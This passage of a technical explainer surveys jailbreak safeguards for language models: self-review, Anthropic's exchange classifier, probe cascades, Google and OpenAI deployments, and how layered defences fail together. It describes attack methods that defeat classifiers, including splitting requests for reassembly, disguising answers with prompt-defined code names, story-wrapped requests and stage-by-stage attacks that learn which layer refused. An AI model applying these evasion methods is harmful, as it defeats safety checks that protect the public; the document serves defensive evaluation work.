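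A streaming classifier can also check the prompt. The streaming model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has two classification heads, small components that turn the model's internal calculations into labels. One labels the prompt and the other labels each token of the reply. The application sends the prompt to the guard and the protected model at the same time, and can interrupt the conversation if the guard flags unsafe content.

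### Having a model review its own answer

A developer without a trained classifier can use the protected model to check its own answers. In *LLM Self Defense* (2023), an early version of this idea, the software puts the finished answer into a new conversation and asks the model whether it is harmful. This leaves out the original prompt, where a jailbreak often relies on a persuasive story or an assigned role, so the reviewing model only has to recognise harmful text rather than resist pressure to write it. The method worked better when the question came after the text, and it reduced attack success to almost zero on the models and attacks of the time.

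*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) describes three variants, in which the reviewer reads only the prompt, only the answer, or both. Leaving out the prompt keeps the attacker's own words away from the reviewer, but it also removes information the reviewer may need to understand the answer. An attacker can still try to make the model include a message to the reviewer in its answer. OpenAI warns developers that a language model used as a guardrail has the same weaknesses as the model it protects.

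The reviewer may also fail to give a usable verdict. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (2023) reports tests in which reviewing models sometimes continued the text they were supposed to judge, or returned nothing. GPT-3.5 was a more accurate reviewer than the smaller models but still rejected too many harmless answers. Current models follow instructions much better, but the application still needs a rule for verdicts it can't parse. OpenAI's sample code asks for a score from 1 to 5 and converts the reviewer's output directly into a number, so a verdict in words would stop the program with an error, which is inconvenient but safer than releasing the answer unchecked. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around a classifier can create jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

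### What separate classifiers could not see

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between Anthropic's original input and output classifiers.

In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless and spreads them across a longer text. The input classifier does not flag the pieces, but the protected model can follow directions to put them together. The request becomes recognisable only when the model starts to respond, after the input classifier has already run.

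In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. An output classifier can recognise some disguises, such as standard encodings, from the answer alone, but it needs the prompt to recognise others. For example, if the prompt gives dangerous chemicals the names of food flavourings, the answer reads like a recipe to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. The classifier could block every text about flavourings, but most of the blocked texts would be about ordinary cooking.

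These attacks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 while it answered four-option science questions from GPQA Diamond. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing would score 25%, so a weapon-builder would have little reason to trust answers obtained through the more damaging attack. The difference between the two results is still worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability. Neither attack used a disguise that can only be understood with the prompt, so the test does not show how much such disguises reduce the model's ability.

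### Reading the prompt and response together

Anthropic's solution, the exchange classifier, first assesses the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Once the model starts to reply, the classifier reads the new tokens in small batches and updates its assessment of the whole exchange. The software stores the calculations for the prompt, so the classifier doesn't have to repeat them for every batch.

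The exchange classifier can therefore read both a hidden request as the model reassembles it and the part of the prompt that gives innocent words their secret meanings. Cunningham and colleagues expected the method to help against both kinds of attack. They needed no special training for it, because they used an ordinary input classifier and had it read the response as well.

Even with the prompt, a classifier less capable than the protected model may fail to follow a puzzle that the model can solve. Reading the prompt also exposes the classifier to text that the attacker wrote, which an output-only classifier never sees. A developer could run both kinds of classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues tested the exchange classifier alone.

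They compared it with a new version of the older two-classifier system. Both systems covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their thresholds gave the same refusal rate on WildChat.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0088 |
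| Attacks that answered all eight questions in at least half the normal detail | 4, found in 27 hours on average | 1, found in 100 hours |
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Classifier that read the response | A smaller internal model | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Compute used by the safeguard | 100 | 150 |
| Refusals in the first week of real use | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The extra 50% applies only to the compute used by the safeguard. If the older pair added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as Anthropic had measured for an earlier version, the exchange classifier would add about 36%.

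### How much 15 vulnerabilities can prove

The vulnerability rate was about 2.1 times lower with the exchange classifier. In its public summary, Anthropic wrote that the new classifier had cut successful jailbreak attempts "by more than half". This conclusion is based on only 15 discoveries.

Suppose the two systems were equally vulnerable per query. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, a share s of 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being in that system. On average it would have had 3.7 of them. The probability that it would have two or fewer is:

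Σ C(15, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(15−k), summed from k = 0 to 2

The terms for zero, one and two vulnerabilities are 1.5%, 7.1% and 16.3%, which add up to 25%, so a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four even if it were no better than the older system. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, running from a rate about 19 times lower than the older system's to one twice as high.

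The calculation treats every query as an independent trial with the same chance of success, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A red-teamer who finds one weakness may soon find several related ones, so the 13 vulnerabilities may come from fewer separate discoveries. The query totals are also imprecise. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to leave out people using the free access for other purposes. The refusal rate depends partly on the classifier being tested.

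The systems also differed in ways unrelated to reading the prompt and response together. They protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. A more serious problem for the comparison is that Anthropic both gave the classifier that reads responses more context and built it from a larger model, and either change could have reduced the number of vulnerabilities. A test against an output-only classifier of the same size would have separated the two effects.

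The lower refusal rate is probably based on far more exchanges than the vulnerability rate, although the two models may have attracted different users. It also fits the results of Wang and colleagues, whose guard models usually refused fewer harmless requests when they were given the response. The argument for greater robustness depends more on the mechanism, since an output-only classifier has no access to a code defined in the prompt. Anthropic's later systems, which also use exchange classifiers but need less compute, had vulnerability rates at least as low, which makes a real improvement more likely.

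## Cheap first checks and probes inside the model

Anthropic's exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced, and it spent nearly all of that compute on harmless conversations. A cascade reduces this waste by using two classifiers in sequence. The screener, which uses little compute, checks every exchange. The main classifier, which is more accurate but uses more compute, checks only the exchanges that the screener flags as suspicious.

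The screener can raise far more false alarms than a classifier that blocks text, because each alarm only leads to another check. In the earlier example of a service with 100 harmful exchanges in a million, a screener that flags 10% of the traffic raises about 100,000 alarms, of which at most 100 are correct. The main classifier then clears almost all of them, and users notice a short delay at most.

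The developer can therefore set the screener's threshold very low. Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the screener flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's own red-teaming. They set the main classifier's threshold separately, so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat on its own.

This kind of cascade saves compute, but it doesn't add a second layer of protection. The software blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, so the cascade misses any attack that either classifier misses. If the screener catches 98% of attacks and the main classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%.

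### What a cascade costs

Let the cost of running the main classifier on all traffic be 1. If the screener costs c and passes on a share e of the traffic, the cascade costs:

cost = c + e

Cunningham and colleagues first used a small language model as the screener. It took about a third as much compute as the main classifier and sent about 10% of traffic on to that classifier. They later replaced the small model with a linear probe, which takes almost no compute and sent on about 5.5%.

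| Arrangement | Screener | Main classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main classifier reads everything | none | 1 | 1 |
| Small language model as screener | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Probe as screener | almost 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

The probe cascade uses about an eighth of the compute of the one with a small language model, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. In the earlier cascade, the screener accounted for 77% of the compute. Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore have saved little, so the developers needed a screener that used less compute.

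The larger savings in the paper combine the cascade with other improvements. The cascade with a small language model used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a newer main classifier and more efficient software accounted for a factor of three. The cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 the formula predicts. The probe cascade used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. If Anthropic's oldest pair of classifiers added 24% to the cost of running the protected model, the probe cascade adds about 0.8%, close to the 1% Anthropic has announced.

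*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind cascade with two thresholds. The software allows prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only those in between to a language model. This saves compute on obvious attacks, but if the probe gives a legitimate prompt a high score, no other classifier can correct the mistake.

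### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a few dozen steps, which engineers also call layers. At each step it computes several thousand numbers, the activations, for every token. They carry information about what the model has worked out from the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

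z = w · a + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The product w · a is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Training sets w and b so that harmful text gets a high score, z. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 3 to 95% and −3 to 5%.

Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all of the model's layers into one list. Probes that used fewer layers stopped fewer attacks.

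The probe needs little extra computation because the protected model has already computed the activations to write its reply. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

To keep a single misleading score from stopping a harmless reply, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens during training:

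z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token in a 16-token window scores 10 and the other 15 score −3, the average is about −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. The high score alone would have given a probability above 99.9%. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through. In live use, the software keeps a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that it only has to store one number between tokens.

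### Why a harmless opening should not count against the probe

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it. Suppose two conversations begin with the same explanation of how crystals form. One continues with a school practical and is labelled "harmless", while the other continues with the purification of a nerve agent and is labelled "harmful". If training gave equal importance to every token, the probe would do best in training by giving the shared opening a 50% probability of being harmful, although it is harmless in both conversations.

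Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more importance to the tokens where the probe is most alarmed. The total penalty, or loss, for an exchange is:

L = Σ qₜ × ℓₜ, with qₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum in the second formula runs over all positions s in the exchange. The penalty at one position, ℓₜ, is −log p if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless, where p is the probability corresponding to the averaged score z̄ₜ. The importance weight qₜ grows quickly with z̄ₜ. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

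The table shows the loss for an invented exchange with averaged scores of −4, −4, −4 and 3 at four positions.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with weights that favour high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's scores are correct, because they were low during the opening and rose when the harmful part began. Equal weights would still produce a large loss for the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the last score is a false alarm that could cut off a legitimate reply, and the new weights penalise it about four times as heavily as equal weights would.

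The probe can't lower its loss by giving everything a low score, because the importance weights always add up to 1. A harmful exchange that scores −4 throughout therefore has a loss of 4.02. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, averaging the scores and weighting the loss each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

### Why a probe adds more than another classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two external classifiers, which are separate language models that read the text of the exchange. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The static test used about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe, fewer than got past the small language model used as the earlier screener. The main classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, let through only slightly fewer attacks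 than the probe. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, a difference that the WildChat refusal rates don't show because they were set to be equal.

The researchers then paired classifiers by taking a weighted average of their scores. The probe and the main classifier together stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Pairing the two external classifiers gave only a modest improvement and used more compute.

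Averaging helps most when the two classifiers make different mistakes. If their errors have the same typical size and a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is smaller by a factor of:

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging reduces the typical error by only 3% when the correlation is 0.9, but by 16% when it is 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the main classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other.

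One likely reason is that the external classifiers must each interpret the text, and a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other. The protected model has to interpret a disguised request correctly before it can give a useful answer, and the probe may be able to detect signs of that interpretation in the activations. The correlations are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

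The result is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data. Weighting the probe and the main classifier equally did almost as well, so the effect was probably small. On the same test, a probe cascade stopped more attacks than the main classifier alone while using 100 times less compute. On real traffic, 5.5% of which goes to the main classifier, the cascade uses only about 18 times less.

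### Results for the production system

Anthropic's final system in the paper, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as production-grade, uses the probe twice. The probe screens every exchange, and if it sends one to the main classifier, the software combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the main classifier gives it −1, the final score is 0.65, so a high probe score can outweigh a low score from the main classifier. An attack that the probe misses completely never reaches the main classifier, so the two classifiers' different strengths help only when the probe detects at least a slight sign of an attack.

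Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it recorded its decisions without acting on them. The combined score flagged 0.05% of the traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe had escalated.

| | Exchange classifier | Cascade with a small language model | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used (oldest system = 100) | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
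| Red-teaming queries | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 0.005 |
| Refusals or flags on real traffic | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that made the system answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

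One vulnerability is too few to show that the production system is safer than the earlier cascade. The production system received 26% of their combined 767,000 queries, so if the two were equally vulnerable per query, it would have at most one of the six vulnerabilities about 51% of the time. Even against Anthropic's oldest system, which had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, a result this favourable would occur by chance 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the production system runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which includes the rates of all the other systems.

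The rules of the paid testing programme also changed after the test of the exchange classifier. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for attacks that answered fewer questions. Participants may have reported fewer partial successes as a result. These changes applied to both cascades, so they affect only comparisons with the older systems.

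Participants in the programme didn't find a universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade either, but outside experts did. Similar experts might therefore still be able to break the production system, even though 1,736 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. The evidence that the system uses less compute is much stronger, because it comes from a month of real traffic and the reduction follows directly from how the cascade works.

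### Probes on long prompts, disguised attacks and new data

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that check only the user's prompt for requests to help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any classifier to identify because a request to exploit a software weakness can closely resemble a request to repair it. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested some of them on prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens, mostly ordinary computer code.

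| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 8% | 99% | 48% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 14% | 75% | 2% | 14% |
| Probe chosen by the researchers | 1% | 11% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 0.7% | 20% | 6% | 21% |

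The first probe fails on attacks in long prompts because it averages over the whole prompt. If a hostile passage of 1,000 tokens scores 5 and the rest of a 900,000-token prompt scores −3, the average is −2.99, almost the same as without the passage. Taking the highest moving average solves this, but it gives a long text many chances to cause a false alarm.

The researchers chose a more complex probe that finds the most suspicious group of ten tokens and learns which tokens within it to weight most heavily. It worked well on long prompts without any long training examples. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times more compute.

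Disguised attacks remained a problem for every classifier in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them by hiding each harmful request in a story. It had no feedback from the probe, so the test was not adaptive. In an earlier version of the test, however, an attack with feedback was not significantly better than a single attempt. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

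These results do not directly contradict Anthropic's. Google's probe that uses the highest moving average resembles the probe Anthropic deployed, but Google trained it without the weighted loss, and it had no access to the response. Google's results do expose a gap in Anthropic's static test, which cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. That limit is only slightly above the average request length that Sharma and colleagues measured on Claude.ai, so many real exchanges are longer.

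Google's own cascade gave better results than the probe alone. One version, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was uncertain, had a lower error score than running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The researchers warn that the margins of error are wide. The score also gives ten times as much weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic as to missed attacks, so a good score doesn't imply that the cascade catches most attacks.

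Some probes appear to respond mainly to alarming words. Tsatsos (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, 2026) trained probes on four open models using the 450 XSTest prompts. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. Tsatsos also cites a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues (not *FreoStream*) in which probes for malicious requests did no better than classifiers that counted words, and both failed on new kinds of data.

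Anthropic's training data includes harmless look-alikes that address this weakness, and the training set is much larger. Even so, Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless science than the external classifiers did, so an application for chemists or security staff should not rely on a probe alone to refuse requests.

A probe also depends on the model whose activations it reads, but it doesn't always need retraining when that model is updated. Tsatsos found that probes trained on four original models worked about as well, without changes, on eight models produced from them by further training. On prompts that the probes had not seen in training, the area under the ROC curve changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. This measure doesn't depend on the probe's threshold, so the developer should still recalibrate the threshold for the new model.

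A basic probe takes little effort to build. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper about software for running probes while a model generates text, trained one on 2,000 online comments in about four minutes on a laptop. The probe read activations from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 82% to 85% of the time, depending on the layer. That is too inaccurate for blocking text but could be useful for screening. However, the developer needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out models usually don't provide.

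### What the laboratories deploy in late 2026

OpenAI uses a cascade that includes what it calls activation classifiers, a broader term that also covers nonlinear probes. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the version for the GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026. A fast classifier scans every conversation for information related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In the two more capable models, Sol and Terra, an activation classifier can also pause a suspicious reply while a separate reasoning model decides whether to release it.

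According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Some of that activity is legitimate work, so the safeguards may not stop ten times as many attacks. OpenAI acknowledges the inconvenience to users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

OpenAI built on these safeguards for its next model, Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity. OpenAI also uses probes to watch its models during development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that activation classifiers inspect every token a model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. They look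 for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards.

Google has also deployed probes. Kramár and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that their findings had informed the deployment of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini.

Anthropic's recent announcements describe what its classifiers block more than how they work. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when Fable 5 launched in June, reported that the model's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The January system's flag rate was 0.05%, but that is a share of exchanges, not sessions. If a session had 20 exchanges, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 1% of sessions would contain one. Fable 5's safeguards also cover far more subjects, including most of biology at launch.

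A flag on Fable 5 also has a milder consequence than a refusal, because the software sends the request to a less capable Claude model. Users still usually get an answer, so Anthropic can accept more false alarms, much as a developer can with a screener. The transfer is still a considerable drawback for a biologist who needs the stronger model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that rewriting the policy and retraining the classifier had reduced these transfers by about 85% for biology.

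For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The classifiers should block everything in the first two. As a safety margin, they also block many low-risk dual use requests, such as requests to scan publicly accessible computers.

Anthropic made Fable 5 available again in July, after a jailbreak led to US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases. The figure does not cover other jailbreaks.

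Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks. Even so, the updated safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, and Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. The newest version, introduced in November in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), still has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

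## Do layers fail independently?

Anthropic's probe and main classifier work well together because they tend to miss different attacks. Most advice on layering takes this for granted. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The argument for layering has four premises:

1. Every layer stops some attacks by itself.
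2. Different layers miss different attacks.
3. An attacker has to get past all the layers at once.
4. Legitimate users can bear the extra false refusals.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Safety engineers often picture layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only where the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a numerical example that applies to any set of safety techniques. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, which is as often as one technique fails alone.

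Real layers usually fall between these extremes. If two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. The first term is then 1%, and the second is ρ times 9%. Independent layers would both miss 1% of attacks, but if ρ is 0.5, they both miss 5.5%. The second layer then stops 45% of the attacks that the first one missed, instead of the 90% a developer would expect if they assumed independence.

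The correlation ρ can reach 1 only if the two layers miss the same share of attacks. If one misses 10% and the other 30%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.51, even when the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses. The same value of ρ can therefore mean that a layer is redundant in one pair but useful in another.

### What seven safeguards stopped by themselves

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the joint failures of seven safeguards. Their main protected model was Vicuna-7B, a chatbot from 2023 with weak safety training. The safeguards were:

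- a likelihood filter that scores the prompt in windows of 16 tokens;
- a statistical test for unusual tokens;
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which checks prompts and responses;
- two probes, which read Vicuna's activations at an early and a middle step of its processing;
- a system prompt that encourages refusals;
- a version of SmoothLLM that votes over four altered copies of the prompt.

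Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable threshold to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. They then attacked each safeguard separately, with 100 harmful goals and three independent runs. The first attack was an automated search that optimised its prompts against whichever safeguard was in place. In the second, a language model revised its prompts based on the replies, but it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. The last column of the table gives the share of 100 harmless prompts that went unanswered. The benchmark's creators wrote these as counterparts to the harmful ones.

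| Safeguard | Success of first attack | Success of second attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.24 | 8% |
| Unusual-token test | 0.74 | 0.24 | 8% |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 | 26% |
| Early probe | 0.75 | 0.21 | 15% |
| Middle probe | 0.73 | 0.21 | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 | 39% |
| Voting over copies | 0.65 | 0.19 | 20% |

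Only the guard model did much to stop the first attack. Voting helped a little, and the other five safeguards had no measurable effect. Two of the rates are slightly above 0.74, probably because the attacks on the safeguards started from prompts that had already worked on the undefended model and then searched further.

The second attack got past the guard model about six times as often as the first, although it had far fewer attempts. At 0.19, the guard model was hardly better than no safeguard. The refusal prompt, which had been useless against the first attack, now gave the best protection. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have kept the guard model and dropped the refusal prompt.

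The likelihood filter's effectiveness also depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a fixed adversarial suffix, which worked on 32% of the goals when there was no safeguard. The filter blocked every prompt that contained it. Because the effectiveness of a layer by itself depends on the attack, a developer has to ask which attacks it stops.

A high block rate doesn't prove that a layer helps. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the study on Llama 2, a model from 2023 with stronger safety training, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those 514 would have failed without the probe.

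Some layers make a model less safe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested eleven defences one at a time on six open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 31.5% of unsafe requests with a paraphrasing step and 7.5% without it. Paraphrasing increased the share on five of the six models. The requests were plainly worded, so they had no adversarial suffix for paraphrasing to break, and rewording may have made some of them look more innocent.

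### Three questions about joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

1. Can an attacker reach the same harmful goals past each of two layers, using new prompts for each?
2. Do the two layers miss the same prompts?
3. How often does an attacker defeat the assembled stack?

The correlation formula applies to a shared set of prompts, as does the question of whether layers miss the same ones. An attacker might achieve a goal against each of two layers separately, but only with prompts that the other layer would catch. The layers would then look equally vulnerable on that goal, although together they might defend against it well.

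For the question about goals, the correlations between pairs that did not include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar average correlation, 0.62, between separate runs of the attack on the undefended model, so the pairs' correlations are not strong evidence of shared blind spots. Five of the 15 pairs were above that average, by at most 0.026, which is far smaller than the margin of error.

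Most of the correlation came from the goals, because some harmful replies are easier to obtain than others whatever the defence. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the attack had reached each goal on the undefended model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The layers did not fail independently, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found no evidence that particular mechanisms shared a weakness. This distinction matters more to a researcher looking for the cause than to a developer, whose layers still protect least against the goals that were easiest to reach without any defence.

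To find out whether layers miss the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on 800 prompts collected from all the searches. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so each also had a correlation of 1 with the undefended model. Anyone who measures correlations between safeguards should include the undefended model, because otherwise layers that block nothing will look like working layers that miss the same prompts.

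They attacked the assembled stacks directly and compared the results with a prediction from the separate tests. The prediction was the share of goals on which every layer in the stack had failed when attacked alone.

| Stack | Attack success, measured | Attack success, predicted | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and unusual-token test | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
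| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Unusual-token test and voting | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| All seven layers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. All six layers together improved on the best single layer, but only from 0.65 to 0.57. Multiplying the six separate rates, as if the layers failed independently, would have given 0.14.

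Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between measurement and prediction to interactions between the layers, but for the pairs, the randomness of the attack may be enough to explain it. If neither layer in a pair did anything, each separate attack would reach 74% of the goals. The results of two runs would have a correlation of 0.62, so by the formula both runs would reach the same goal 67% of the time. The separate tests would then predict an attack success rate of 67% for a stack whose true rate is 74%, which is about the gap in the table. Whatever the cause, predictions from separate tests made these stacks look safer than they were.

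### Two judges, or a judge and a rule

Separately built components often fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a task. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern in code written by twelve AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

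Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar pattern among safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that search each action's text for patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, almost exactly what independence predicts.

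Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the share of actions that the whole stack misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge was worth about a third of an independent layer. When Yang also counted actions referred to a human as misses, every pair of judges was worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, while the rules paired with a single judge were worth between 1.9 and 2.1 layers. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, as each pairing of DeepSeek's model with another judge was worth about 1.3 layers.

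A layer's accuracy when tested alone was a poor guide to what it added to a stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%. But three judges combined with the improved rules caught no more actions than the same judges combined with the original rules, because the judges already caught the actions that the extra rules were good at detecting.

A layer that fails independently can still be weak. On the part of the test that covered cloud services and similar systems, the original rules missed 53% of harmful actions. On a set of risky code snippets from another team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the failures of paired rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang's statistical test did not establish independence for any pair. No attacker in the study adapted to the safeguards, but someone who knows the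 rules could write actions that none of them matches.

Other evidence supports combining different kinds of safeguard, as Anthropic does with its probe and main classifier. Bayoumi and colleagues found that two ways of hardening the prompt failed on largely the same requests. But combining different kinds helps only if both safeguards catch something. Two of Alotaibi and Ahmed's four pairs combined different kinds: the middle probe with the refusal prompt, and the unusual-token test with voting. Neither pair did better than its stronger member, and in each pair at least one safeguard was not stopping the attack at all.

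### Getting past the layers one at a time

A harmful reply reaches the attacker only if every layer lets it through. But the attacker may be able to defeat the layers one at a time if refusals show which layer blocked the prompt. Similarly, a lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations, but a burglar needs at most 300 tries if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position.

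McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built an open pipeline to test this. An input classifier scored each prompt to Qwen3-14B, an open model, and an output classifier scored each response. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and the software blocked the exchange if either score was above a threshold. The output classifier received only the response, so that text written to fool the input classifier would not reach it directly.

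The best classifier tested was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters, given instructions and a few worked examples. It did better than several open guard models, including ShieldGemma, which Google made from the same model. Existing attacks never succeeded against the Gemma 2 pipeline on ClearHarm, a set of questions whose answers could cause severe harm. Attacking the pipeline stage by stage succeeded 71% of the time, and an attack developed on a different pipeline succeeded 33% of the time.

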